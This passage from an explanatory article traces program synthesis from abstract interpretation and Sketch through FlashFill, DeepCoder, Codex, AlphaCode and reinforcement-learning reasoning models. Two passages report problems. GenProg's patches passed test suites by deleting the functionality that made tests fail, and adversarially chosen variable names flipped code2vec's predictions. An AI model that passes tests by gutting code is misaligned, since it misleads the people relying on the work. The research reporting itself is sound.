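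The missing idea can determine whether the code is correct. Suppose a school uses the example to average exam marks, entering 0 for pupils who were absent. The graph and the recognised plans are the same, but the program is now wrong, because line 10 would treat a pupil who sat the exam and scored 0 as absent. The same line is correct for orders, where 0 can only mean that there was no order. Analysis of the ten lines alone could not reveal this difference.

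Biggerstaff and his colleagues concluded that a tool has to use informal evidence, including names, comments and knowledge of the subject, and that its answers will be plausible rather than certain. Their own tool, DESIRE, left the final judgement to a person. Koenemann and Robertson had already recommended that kind of tool in 1991, because the programmers they studied spent much of their time searching for relevant code by name. However, names can be wrong or out of date, so a tool that relies on them can make the same mistakes as a person who does.

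### Proving facts about every input

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, aims to establish with certainty how a program behaves, not what it is for. An analyser runs the program on approximations, each of which stands for many possible values. One simple approximation keeps only a number's sign. A positive number times a negative one is always negative, so the analyser can determine the sign of the product without knowing either number. A positive number plus a negative one could be positive, negative or zero, so the analyser records the sign of the sum as "unknown".

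Ranges carry more information. Suppose an analyser tracks the smallest and largest values that `clients` could have. Before the loop, the range is 0 to 0. Each pass adds 1, so the range is 0 to 1 after at most one pass, 0 to 2 after at most two, and so on without end, because the list could have any length. The Cousots solved this with a technique called widening, which substitutes infinity for a bound that keeps growing. The range becomes "0 or more". Another pass turns this into "1 or more", which lies inside the range already recorded, so the analyser can stop after a few steps with a result that covers lists of every length.

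The analyser now reaches line 9, which divides by `clients`. The range includes 0, so it warns of a possible division by zero. The warning is correct, because the program crashes on an empty list. It also warns about line 10, where `inactive` is likewise 0 or more and the difference could be 0. This is another real bug, which appears in any month when nobody orders anything. A programmer might fix line 10 like this:

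```
if inactive < clients:
    active_average = total / (clients - inactive)
```

Division by zero is now impossible on that line, yet the analyser still warns about it. From the new test, it infers that `clients` is at least 1, but its range for `inactive` still has no upper limit, so the two ranges allow both variables to be 5. This false alarm arises because the analyser keeps a separate range for each variable and so loses the relation between them. In 1978 Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs published a form of the analysis that also tracks inequalities between variables. It can record that `clients - inactive` is at least 1, which removes the false alarm but requires more computation.

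The method may warn about harmless code, but if it gives no warning, the error it checks for can't happen on any input, provided the analyser models the programming language correctly. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because a false alarm is a failure to decide. PROUST and Wills's recogniser offered no comparable guarantee about the code they failed to match.

Abstract interpretation also worked on much larger programs. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser from the Cousots' group in Paris, examined the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C. It proved that the software was free of a class of errors, including division by zero, and raised no false alarms. Its designers had tuned it closely to that family of programs, and an analyser without such tuning can produce more warnings than anyone will read. A clean result also does not show that a program does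 what its users want. The school's version of the example would pass if its divisions were guarded against zero, but it would still misreport the marks.

### Verdicts on automatic programming in the 1980s

After more than a decade on the Programmer's Apprentice, Rich and Waters assessed the wider field in 1988 in *Automatic Programming: Myths and Prospects*. They thought no system could do all three things that people commonly hoped for: serve people who can't program, write any kind of software, and work without human help. Someone who makes a brief request relies on the listener to know the subject, so a system that took brief requests in every field would need knowledge of every field. They also argued that requirements can't be complete at the outset, because people discover what they want partly by seeing what they get.

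They did expect progress from systems that aimed for only part of this goal. A program generator can serve non-programmers if it covers only one narrow field. A very high-level language can be general and automatic if its users are programmers. An assistant can be general if a programmer makes the hard decisions. This was the idea behind the Apprentice, and people used KIDS the same way.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system (and is not the Brooks who proposed the theory of beacons), was more pessimistic. His 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* separates difficulties inherent in software, such as working out exactly what a system should do, from those that come only from how people currently produce it, such as expressing the result in a programming language. *Let's talk about LLMs*, a 2026 blog post, notes that eliminating the second kind of work makes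 programmers ten times as productive only if it takes up at least nine-tenths of their effort. Brooks had elsewhere suggested that coding takes about a sixth of the time on a software task. If so, instant coding would make the whole task only 1.2 times as fast.

Brooks therefore expected little from automatic programming, by which he meant program synthesis. He quoted the computer scientist David Parnas, who thought the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than was then available. Brooks allowed exceptions, such as generators of programs for sorting and for solving differential equations. In those fields, a few parameters describe each problem, and there are many known solution methods and explicit rules for choosing among them.

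The blog post applies the same argument to language models and concludes that they can't make programmers ten times as productive. The arithmetic is sound, but the limit applies only to tools that speed up coding and leave the rest of the work to people. A system that also asked users what they needed, designed the software and tested it would reduce the other five-sixths of the work as well.

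## How did search and examples make synthesis practical?

Theorem provers needed rules for deriving programs, and plan recognisers needed libraries of stock fragments. In the 2000s, synthesis researchers turned increasingly to search, in which a computer generates candidate programs and tests each one against the specification. Bodik and Torlak (2012), in *Synthesizing Programs with Constraint Solvers*, argue that with search, people only have to describe what the program may look like, which is easier than writing a nearly complete set of derivation rules.

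### Why trying every program fails

Take a tiny language with three leaves, a, b and 1, and two operators, plus and minus. An expression's depth is the number of operations nested inside one another, so a has depth 0, a + b has depth 1 and (a + b) − 1 has depth 2. Every expression is either a leaf or an operator applied to two shallower expressions. If N(d) is the number of expressions up to depth d, then

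N(d) = 3 + 2 · N(d − 1)²

*CSE 291*, a set of course notes on program synthesis, gives the same rule for one leaf and one operator. The squaring makes the numbers explode:

| Maximum depth | Number of expressions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 885 |
| 3 | 1,566,453 |
| 4 | about 4.9 trillion |

A computer that tests a million expressions a second finishes depth 3 in under two seconds but needs 57 days for depth 4. This language also can't express `larger`, which needs an "if". The form "if p ≥ q then r else s" has four slots, so adding it makes the number of expressions grow with the fourth power of the number up to the previous depth. The number up to depth 2 rises from 885 to about 108 million.

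### Merging programs that agree

Many of these expressions are redundant. Suppose the specification is a single example with a = 3 and b = 5. Then a + b and b + a both give 8, and a − 1, b − a and 1 + 1 all give 2. The 21 expressions up to depth 1 produce only 11 different values, so the search can keep one expression for each value and discard the other ten.

The reduction grows with depth, because the search builds larger expressions only from those it keeps. At depth 2 it constructs 245 expressions instead of 885. Their values all lie between −14 and 20, so the search keeps at most 35 of them and constructs at most 2,453 expressions at depth 3 instead of 1.5 million.

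Researchers call this observational equivalence. According to Solar-Lezama, two groups published it independently within a few months of each other in 2013. It is much weaker than real program equivalence. For instance, the search treats the expressions b − a and 1 + 1 as the same until someone supplies an example that separates them, such as a = 7 and b = 2. Each new example separates some merged expressions, so the search has to start again and merges fewer of them the next time.

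Merging two expressions that agree now is safe only if they will also agree inside any larger program. Solar-Lezama gives the example of (x + 2)/5 and x − 2, which both equal 1 when x is 3. If an earlier line of the program adds 5 to x, the first gives 2 and the second gives 6. This problem doesn't arise in arithmetic formulas, which never change their variables, but ordinary programs change theirs constantly. In *Bottom-Up Synthesis of Memory Mutations with Separation Logic*, Ferdowsi and Peleg call current versions of the technique severely limited.

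Solar-Lezama says this kind of search is hard to extend beyond a handful of terms, even with aggressive merging. It also does badly when a program needs an unusual constant, since a search that has only the number 1 must build 3,600 by addition.

### Proposing and refuting

Testing a candidate on a few examples is quick, but a formula such as the one for `larger` covers infinitely many inputs. Counterexample-guided synthesis uses a small set of examples to search for a program that satisfies the whole formula. One component proposes a program that is right on every example so far. Another looks for an input on which the program violates the formula, and that input becomes a new example for the next round. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues built their synthesizer, Sketch, around this loop and described it in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006).

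Here is the loop for `larger`, in a language that has a, b and "if" but no arithmetic:

1. There are no examples yet, so the proposer returns the shortest program, a. The checker looks for a pair on which this is wrong and finds (0, 1).
2. On (0, 1) the output must be 1, so the proposer returns b. The checker finds (1, 0).
3. Neither a nor b is right on both pairs. The shortest program that is right on both is "if a ≥ b then a else b". The checker finds no counterexample, and the loop ends.

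The checker is usually an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. It receives the negation of the specification, with the candidate in place of the unknown function. For the candidate a, the negation simplifies to "b is greater than a", which is true for (0, 1). If the solver proves that no values make the negation true, the candidate is correct for all whole numbers, not just the ones in the examples.

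The candidates the search proposes depend on the language it is given. Alur and colleagues also allowed addition, subtraction and the constants 0 and 1. After a and b failed, their search proposed the constant 1, which is right on both (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the checker refuted it with (0, 0). The search then proposed a + b, which is right on all three pairs, and the checker refuted that with (1, 1). The search reached the conditional after that. It had generated about 200 expressions and stored about 80, but it sent only five to the checker, the step that takes the most computation.

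### Programs with holes

Sketch reduced the search further by having the programmer write most of the program. The programmer writes a slow but obviously correct version as the specification, and a fast version with `??` in place of the hard parts. Sketch fills these holes with constants so that the two versions agree on every input.

One small task is to find the rightmost 0 in a row of bits and return a row with a single 1 in that position. For 1010 0111, the answer is 0000 1000. A loop that examines each bit in turn does this correctly but slowly. A programmer who remembers that some trick exists, involving two additions, but not its details, can write

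```
~(x + ??) & (x + ??)
```

where `~` flips every bit and `&` keeps a 1 only where both sides have one. Sketch fills in 0 and 1. The result uses a few machine instructions and no loop.

Sketch handles only finite programs, which take inputs of a fixed size and always stop within a fixed number of steps. This avoids the halting problem, because both versions become large but finite circuits of true-or-false values. The restriction also limits the guarantee to the input sizes checked. Sketch rediscovered Karatsuba's method, a fast way to multiply large numbers, but checked the program only for 12-bit numbers. The program is correct for numbers of any length, but a person has to prove that.

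The most demanding test was the AES cipher, a standard method of encryption. Fast versions of AES replace much of the algebra with lookup tables, and programmers normally derive a formula for the tables and write a separate program to generate them. Solar-Lezama and colleagues left the tables as a hole of 32,768 unknown bits. Sketch filled it in a little over an hour, after 655 rounds of the loop. One stage of the cipher takes 256 bits of input, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible examples, but 655 were enough to determine the tables. The completed program performed 50,000 encryptions in 21.3 milliseconds, compared with 19.7 milliseconds for a version experts had tuned by hand and nearly 20 seconds for the specification.

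An earlier system, StreamBit, had also produced fast ciphers, but its users had to express their ideas as rules for rewriting programs. Only one of its developers could write anything substantial with it. Sketch was easier to use because a sketch looks like an ordinary program with pieces missing.

### A common contest

By 2013 several groups had built synthesizers, each with its own input language, so nobody could compare them. SyGuS, short for syntax-guided synthesis, gave them a shared format in which each problem consists of a formula and a grammar of permitted programs. An annual contest began in 2014. *Results and Analysis of SyGuS-Comp’15* (2016) describes two tracks that the organisers added in the second year, one for arithmetic with conditionals and one for loop invariants, facts that stay true on every pass of a loop and that verification tools need for their proofs. A track for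 learning from examples followed a year later, according to *SyGuS-Comp 2016* (2016).

The review article *Search-based Program Synthesis* tracks the results from 2014 to 2017. One family of problems generalises `larger` to n numbers. In 2014 every solver managed two numbers, one managed three and none managed four. By 2017 solvers could handle ten numbers in less than five seconds and up to 21 in 35 minutes. The program for 21 numbers contained 1,621 symbols. A second set of problems, on bit manipulation, came from a 2013 programming competition in which some human teams had used huge computing clusters. Solvers solved none of these problems in 2014 and all of them in 2017, most in under ten seconds each. Solar-Lezama adds that the 2019 winner solved every bit-manipulation problem in the contest.

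Enumeration could not directly reach a program of 1,621 symbols. EUSolver, which won the general track in 2017, divides the problem so that it needs to enumerate only small pieces. For `larger`, the program `a` is right on some examples and `b` is right on the rest. EUSolver then looks for a test that separates the two groups, and `a ≥ b` does. With more numbers, it assembles many such tests into a tree, using a standard machine-learning method that picks the most informative test first.

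These results don't cover recursive programs, which the contest format excluded because the grammar couldn't include calls to the function being synthesized. Solvers did best with a single unknown function, a complete specification and a restricted grammar, according to *Search-based Program Synthesis*, but most real software meets none of these conditions.

The technique still found practical uses, such as protecting encryption circuits. An attacker can sometimes extract a secret key from such a circuit by measuring how long its outputs take to change. Making all paths through the circuit the same length prevents this, and a grammar can easily express that requirement. Eldib and colleagues used EUSolver to produce these circuits automatically, and one was smaller than an equivalent that other researchers had built by hand.

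### Random changes

Other researchers searched by changing programs at random. Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised around 1990, maintains a population of programs and scores each on a set of tests. The computer keeps the best ones and alters them or swaps parts between them to form the next generation.

Claire Le Goues and colleagues applied this idea to repairing software. In 2012 they reported that their system, GenProg, had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs at an average cost of about $8 each. They counted a bug as fixed if the patched program passed its test suite. Three years later, Zichao Qi and colleagues examined the patches and concluded that GenProg had correctly fixed only two of the bugs. Many of the patches deleted the functionality that caused a test to fail. The tests served as GenProg's specification, but they left out most of what users needed from the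 software.

Stochastic superoptimisation looks for a faster program that does the same thing as an existing one. STOKE, which Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken published in 2013, makes random edits to machine instructions. It accepts every improvement and occasionally an edit that makes the program worse, so the search doesn't get stuck. On one multiplication routine used in encryption, it found code that ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of a leading compiler at its highest common optimisation setting.

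Alur and colleagues adapted STOKE's method to their benchmarks. The adapted search accepts an edit that makes a program fail one more example about 61% of the time, and one that makes it fail two more about 37% of the time. Plain enumeration with merging did better on all but two benchmarks.

A likely reason is that a program's test score is a poor guide to how close it is to being right. The program `if a ≥ b then b else a` is wrong on every pair of unequal numbers, yet swapping the final `b` and `a` would make it correct. The program `a` is right about half the time, but changing one symbol cannot turn it into `larger`. Alur and colleagues suggest that good rules for discarding programs may be easier to devise than good scores for guiding random edits.

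### From Summers to Excel

All the contest solvers in the early years started from a formula, but research on learning from examples is much older. In 1977 Phillip Summers described a system that turned a short series of examples into a recursive LISP program. One of his tasks was to put each element of a list into a list of its own:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| [ ] | [ ] |
| [p] | p |
| [p, q] | [[p], [q]] |
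| [p, q, r] | [[p], [q], [r]] |

For each row, the system first worked out which elementary steps build the output from the input. It then compared successive rows. Each output consists of the input's first element, wrapped in its own list, followed by what the previous row's steps would produce from the remaining elements. If that pattern continues for ever, the program is "wrap the first element, then do the same to the rest", with an empty list as the stopping case.

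Deductive systems needed an induction hypothesis to produce a recursive call. Summers's system derived the call from a regularity, which took far less search but gave no proof that the regularity would persist. It also considered only the shape of the lists, so it could reverse a list but couldn't sort one or construct `larger`, because both require comparing values.

Sumit Gulwani, a researcher at Microsoft, made the approach useful to the public by choosing a narrower task. His FlashFill, published in 2011, learns to rearrange text in spreadsheets. *Search-based Program Synthesis* gives an example in which "Nancy FreeHafer" should become "FreeHafer, N.". The programs it writes can join pieces of text, copy part of the input, or insert fixed characters. One program that works here copies everything after the first space, adds a comma and a space, copies the first letter of the input, and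 adds a full stop.

A huge number of other programs also fit. The output has 13 characters, and there are 4,096 ways to cut it into consecutive pieces. Each piece may have several origins. For example, the letter N could be the first character of the input, the first capital letter, or a fixed N unrelated to the input. If every possible piece had ten origins, about 31 trillion programs would produce this output.

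FlashFill stores such a set without listing its members. It builds a graph whose 14 points are the gaps between characters, including both ends of the text, with an arrow for each of the 91 stretches of text between two points. On each arrow it records the ways of producing that stretch. Any route from the first point to the last, with one choice per arrow, is a program that fits the example. With ten choices per arrow, 910 entries represent all 31 trillion programs. Researchers call this a version space. When the user gives a second example, FlashFill builds another graph and computes the programs common to both.

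FlashFill must then pick one program. A program that prints "FreeHafer, N." for everybody fits the first example, so FlashFill ranks simple programs that copy from the input above ones full of fixed text. Ranking can't settle every case. "Everything after the first space" and "everything after the last space" give the same result for Nancy FreeHafer, but for Mary Ann Smith they give "Ann Smith, M." and "Smith, M.". The user has to provide another example to show which one they want.

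Solar-Lezama describes FlashFill, which Microsoft included in Excel 2013, as the first commercial application of program synthesis. A user types a result or two next to the original data, and Excel offers to fill in the rest of the column. The user doesn't see a program and needn't know that one exists. People who can't program can therefore use FlashFill, but they must check the results by eye and can easily miss an error in a long column.

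### Neural networks as guides

Enumeration treats every operation as equally promising. A programmer who sees an output in ascending order will think of sorting first, and a neural network can learn to make similar guesses. In 2017 Matej Balog and colleagues at Cambridge and Microsoft Research published DeepCoder, which writes programs in a small language for lists of integers, with operations such as sorting, reversing, summing and keeping only the positive elements.

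DeepCoder's network takes five input-output pairs and estimates how likely the target program is to use each of the language's 34 components. A conventional search then tries the likely components first. Three steps with 34 choices each give 39,304 combinations, but only 216 if the network correctly narrows the choices to six components. Balog and colleagues trained the network without human-written code by generating random programs and running them to get examples.

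The DeepCoder paper measured how long a search needed to solve a given share of 500 three-step problems. The network's predictions made a depth-first search, which was already fast, about 3 to 15 times as fast, and a slower enumerative search about 30 to 60 times as fast. The gains were smallest when the search had to solve most of the problems, which suggests that the predictions helped least on the harder ones. The network didn't write programs or extend the range of programs the search could express. DeepSynth, a later system, applies the same idea to other small languages by converting the predictions into a probability for each grammar rule.

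DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, also changes the language. It alternates between solving a collection of related tasks and searching its solutions for recurring fragments. It adds these fragments to the language as new operations, so programs that use them become shorter. DreamCoder also trains a network to guide the search, partly on random programs generated from the current language.

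Polikarpova's slides *big ideas in program synthesis* (2023) show how this works for lists. From easy tasks, DreamCoder learns an operation that filters a list. It uses that to build one that finds the maximum, and then one that finds the nth element in order of size. Sorting then takes a single line, which retrieves each element in turn. Written in the original operations, the same program is several lines of nested loops. Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding that version by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years, whereas DreamCoder found a sorting program in under ten minutes once it had the new operations.

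DreamCoder was also tested on 108 text-editing problems from the 2017 SyGuS contest. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of them before training and 79.6% after training on 128 other text-editing problems. The average solution time fell from 235 seconds to 40. Under the contest's more generous limits, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the 82.4% solved by the best contestant, which had received a different hand-made set of operations for each problem.

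### How much the restrictions contributed

Each of these systems depended on people to rule out most programs in advance. Sketch used a human-written template, FlashFill used a language for rearranging text, and DeepCoder used a set of 34 components. Solar-Lezama observes that the biggest successes came in specialised domains where developers had "baked in" constraints on the programs.

Solar-Lezama and colleagues measured how much such help sped up Sketch. One benchmark counts the 1s in a 16-bit number by repeatedly shifting the bits and adding neighbouring groups. Sketch took 1,594 seconds when the number of rounds, the size of each shift and the other constants were all unknown. It took 22 seconds when the researchers specified that the first shift is by one place and that each later shift is a multiple of the one before. This hint doesn't give away the answer, but it produced a larger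 speed-up than DeepCoder's network gave to depth-first search.

DreamCoder is a partial exception, because it improves its own language. In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave it only some basic operations from the LISP of 1959 and 20 simple list-processing tasks. It solved them all and rediscovered standard tools for processing lists, but this took about a year of processor time, spread over five days on 64 processors. In most other experiments it began with operations that people had chosen for the subject, and it always needed related tasks that gradually increased in difficulty.

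Sketch's checker can judge whether programs are equivalent more reliably than most programmers can by reading code. When it accepts a program, that program is correct on all 2²⁵⁶ inputs. But it can do this only for finite programs, and the proposer needs no account of what the program is for. FlashFill has no representation of surnames and would apply the same rule to chemical formulas. GenProg could delete a feature if no test required it. None of these systems could explain the purpose of an unfamiliar program in a general-purpose language or predict the effects of changing it, so their results are not evidence of general program understanding.

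The programs also stayed fairly small, and the specifications had to be formulas, examples or other code. As Solar-Lezama notes, search techniques from before language models couldn't use a request in ordinary language.

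## How did language models learn to write general code?

Language models can turn a request in ordinary language into code in the same general-purpose languages that programmers use. They learned to do this from the enormous amount of code that people had published, much of it with English explanations beside it. This was possible because people write code in predictable ways.

### The predictability of code

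*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) used n-gram models to measure how predictable code is. For example, a programmer who has typed `for(i=0;i<10` will nearly always continue with `;i++)`. An n-gram model guesses the next token, a small unit of text such as a word, a name or a bracket, from the few tokens before it. To estimate how likely a semicolon is after `i < 10`, the model counts how often that sequence occurs in a collection of code and how often a semicolon follows it.

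The measure was cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/4 gives 2 bits and a probability of 1/256 gives 8. On English text, cross-entropy was about 10 bits per token with no context and just under 8 with several tokens of context. On ten Java projects it was far lower, in some cases under 2.

Part of this difference comes from Java's grammar, which requires brackets and semicolons in fixed places. To see whether grammar explained all of it, Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each project and tested it on the other nine. Every project was easier to predict from its own code than from another project's, so the models had also learned the habits of particular teams. In a thesis replicating this kind of study, Musfiqur Rahman concluded that much of the apparent predictability is an artefact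 of the programming language. The two findings are compatible, because the ten-project experiment shows that grammar isn't the whole explanation but doesn't measure how much it contributes.

Counting token sequences is a limited way to model code. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows a trillion three-token sequences, most of which never appear in any collection, and on Java the gains from using longer sequences levelled off after three or four tokens. Sequences that short usually leave out the comment that explains a line of code, because it is further away.

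### Naming functions with code2vec

Neural networks could use a whole function at once. In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained one to predict a Java function's name from its body. Their software converts the code into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts nest, and extracts paths that connect one name or value to another. The network turns each path into a list of numbers, then averages these lists into one that represents the function, giving more weight to the paths that matter most. It uses that list to estimate a probability for every name in its vocabulary.

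After training on 14 million functions, code2vec could recognise a loop that copies an array backwards and suggest the name `reverseArray`. It scored 58.4 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 49.9 for the best earlier method. The lists of numbers it learned for names also captured some of their meaning. Adding the lists for `equals` and `toLowerCase` gave a result closest to the list for `equalsIgnoreCase`.

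But code2vec relied heavily on variable names, as Alon and colleagues acknowledged. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* with a function that sorts an array. The model first predicted the name `sort` with 98.5% confidence. When they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted `contains` with 99.97% confidence. Adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` changed the prediction to `escape`. Neither change altered what the function does, and renaming would not have affected Wills's plan recogniser.

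Yefet and colleagues found the misleading names by calculating which ones would push the network towards a chosen wrong answer, and few programmers would pick such names by accident. Still, the result shows that a single name could outweigh everything else in the function. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) cites a study by Kang and colleagues in which code2vec's representations of tokens did not reliably help with other tasks, such as writing comments or finding duplicated code. Code2vec could also only choose from names that appeared in its training data, so it couldn't write sentences or programs.

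### Training on the next token

Large language models, like the n-gram models of Hindle and colleagues, predict the next token. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. This reduces cross-entropy, the same measure used for the n-gram models. Unlike an n-gram model, the network can use hundreds or thousands of earlier tokens, and it can handle sequences that did not appear in its training data.

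The model writes a program one token at a time, adding each token to a text that begins with the request in English. Python programmers often put a short description, called a docstring, at the top of a function. In published code, the lines after a docstring usually do what it describes, so a model that predicts those lines well is turning a specification into a program.

Predicting text is a different goal from writing correct code. If a model writes `<=` where `larger` needs `>=`, it has made one poor prediction among dozens of good ones, but the function is useless. Training also rewards the model for imitating whatever code it is given, including bad code.

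### Codex and HumanEval

In 2021 OpenAI built Codex by training versions of its GPT language models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes the model and a test for it called HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Each problem includes a function's name and docstring, along with an average of 7.7 tests. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to most public ones. They graded answers by running them against the tests, since a correct program can look nothing like the reference solution.

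One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting positions from 0, so that [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12. Codex passed the tests for it in a single attempt about 17% of the time. On a harder problem, undoing a simple scrambling of a string, it passed 0.5% of the time. The chance of at least one success rises to about 84% with ten attempts at the first problem, and to about 39% with 100 attempts at the second.

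Chen and colleagues therefore reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. For each problem they generated n programs, counted the c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures. Suppose a model writes five programs, of which two pass, and k is 2. There are ten ways to pick two programs from five and three ways to pick two of the three failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7.

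Estimating pass@2 from the observed pass rate of 2/5 as 1 − (3/5)², or 0.64, uses a formula that comes out too low on average. Suppose a model passes exactly half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75, and a researcher draws only two programs. A quarter of the time both programs fail, and this formula and the correct one each give 0. A quarter of the time both pass, and each formula gives 1. In the remaining half, one program passes, and this formula gives 0.75 while the correct one gives 1. This formula therefore averages 0.625, and the correct one averages 0.75. Chen and colleagues drew 200 programs per problem to make their estimates steadier.

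With one attempt per problem, GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none of the problems in HumanEval. GPT-J, an open model whose training data included some GitHub code, solved 11.4%, and Codex solved 28.8%. With 100 attempts, Codex solved 70.2%. A version of Codex with extra training on correct, self-contained functions solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. The 100-attempt figures rely on the tests to pick out a correct program. When the researchers instead submitted the program that this version rated most probable, it solved 44.5%, so its ratings often failed to pick out a correct program even when it had written one.

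HumanEval also had too few tests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, later took 50 HumanEval problems that one of their models had passed, checked a solution to each by hand, and found that 30% of the solutions were wrong. The model had made 200 attempts at each problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass the tests.

Codex had other weaknesses. Chen and colleagues built docstrings by chaining simple steps, such as "convert the string to lowercase", and found that each extra step cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can program two such steps can program ten. Another docstring asked for a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of w, x, y and z. Codex's function did not subtract 4 from w, and it returned only the product of z and w. Codex also wrote worse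 code when its prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt told it to write correct code, and this gap was wider in larger models.

The researchers also trained a version to describe what a given function does, and graded 1,640 of its descriptions by hand. It was right 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for writing code under similar settings. In one common error, the function's name misled the model into describing an unrelated problem, much as a changed variable name had misled code2vec.

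Newer models soon exceeded these scores. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 47.0% with one attempt for a later OpenAI model and 69.5% for a fine-tuned version of Meta's Code Llama.

### AlphaCode

HumanEval's docstrings mostly describe the steps a program should take, whereas programming contests give a goal and leave the competitor to find a method. In one problem that Li and colleagues reproduce, a person types a string but may press backspace in place of any letter, and the program must decide whether a given second string could result. A good solution, which the problem doesn't mention, compares the strings from the end, because each backspace removes both the letter it replaces and the one before it.

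Li and colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaCode to solve such problems. They trained it on 715 gigabytes of GitHub code in a dozen languages, then on past contest problems with human solutions. For each new problem, it generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. It ran each program on the one or two example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, which were about 99% of them. For roughly a tenth of the problems, no program passed.

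Thousands of programs could remain, but the researchers allowed only ten submissions per problem. A second model generated more inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Correct programs tend to form large groups because they give the same outputs, while incorrect ones can fail in many different ways. The grouping relies on observational equivalence, as earlier synthesizers did.

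Li and colleagues simulated entering AlphaCode in ten contests from December 2021 on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. The contests took place after the team had collected its training data, so AlphaCode could not have copied the answers. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, about the middle of the field. That corresponded to a rating of 1238, higher than the ratings of 72% of people who had recently entered a contest.

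AlphaCode solved more problems when it generated more programs, but each tenfold increase added less. On a separate set of contest problems, its largest model solved 16.9% with 1,000 programs per problem, 23.9% with 10,000, 28.2% with 100,000 and 31.8% with a million. Grouping the programs raised the last figure to 34.2%. AlphaCode still searched through candidate programs, as Sketch and EUSolver did, but it used a model of what people write instead of a hand-made grammar. The model let the search cover general-purpose languages, although fewer than one program in 100 passed even the example tests.

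### Rewarding programs that pass

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. For code, the result is usually whether a program passes its tests. *CodeRL* (2022), an early example, also used test results to regenerate programs that failed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, prints a reward function of this kind in a couple of dozen lines. The function runs a program's tests and returns 1 if they all pass within three seconds and 0 otherwise.

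The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the software computes how many standard deviations each answer's reward lies from the group's average. If four of the 16 programs pass, earning a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting. Each passing answer then scores about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the passing answers more likely and those of the failing answers less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at each step. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

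DeepSeek first tried this on a model that had no human examples of reasoning to imitate. It asked only that the model write out its reasoning before the answer, and did not reward any particular way of reasoning. During training, the model's reasoning grew to thousands of tokens, in which it checked its steps and tried alternatives. When the company doubled the maximum length late in training, both length and scores rose sharply. A model that reasons first can compare methods or trace through an example before it writes any code, whereas Codex had to start writing a program without planning the rest.

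OpenAI measured the effect on Codeforces in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). GPT-4o is an ordinary language model, and the others learned to reason through reinforcement learning:

| Model | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with hand-designed selection | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

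OpenAI tested its own models by simulating contests held after it had collected their training data. Most of these models date from 2024, so their ratings are also historical. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 isn't strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues used different contests and calculated the percentile against a different group of participants.

OpenAI gave the o1-ioi model extra training for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it competed under the same rules as the human contestants. It generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and used a method much like AlphaCode's to choose 50 submissions. It scored 213 points out of 600. When OpenAI lifted the limit and submitted all the programs, it scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. As with Codex, the system had generated good programs but failed to select them. On the same problems, o3 later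 scored 396 with 50 submissions and a much simpler selection rule.

Part of o3's advantage came from checking its own programs, which OpenAI says the model learned to do in training. For problems whose answers are hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared its outputs with those of the fast one. Sketch also compared a slow version with a fast one, but it covered every input of a given size. In OpenAI's example, o3 compared its programs on ten random strings of at most four letters. The comparison could also miss errors caused by misreading the problem, since both programs could be wrong in the same way.

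By late 2026, AI systems wrote much of the code at the companies that build them. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that, by its own count, its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May.

### The agent loop

Much of this code comes from coding agents. Most programming means changing existing software, whereas a contest program is written from scratch in a single file. In an agent, ordinary software runs the model's commands and adds each result to the text, which the model then continues. Some training now resembles this loop. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an openly available model for code research, reports a training exercise with 81,000 contest problems in which the model can receive details of errors, timeouts and wrong outputs and then try again.

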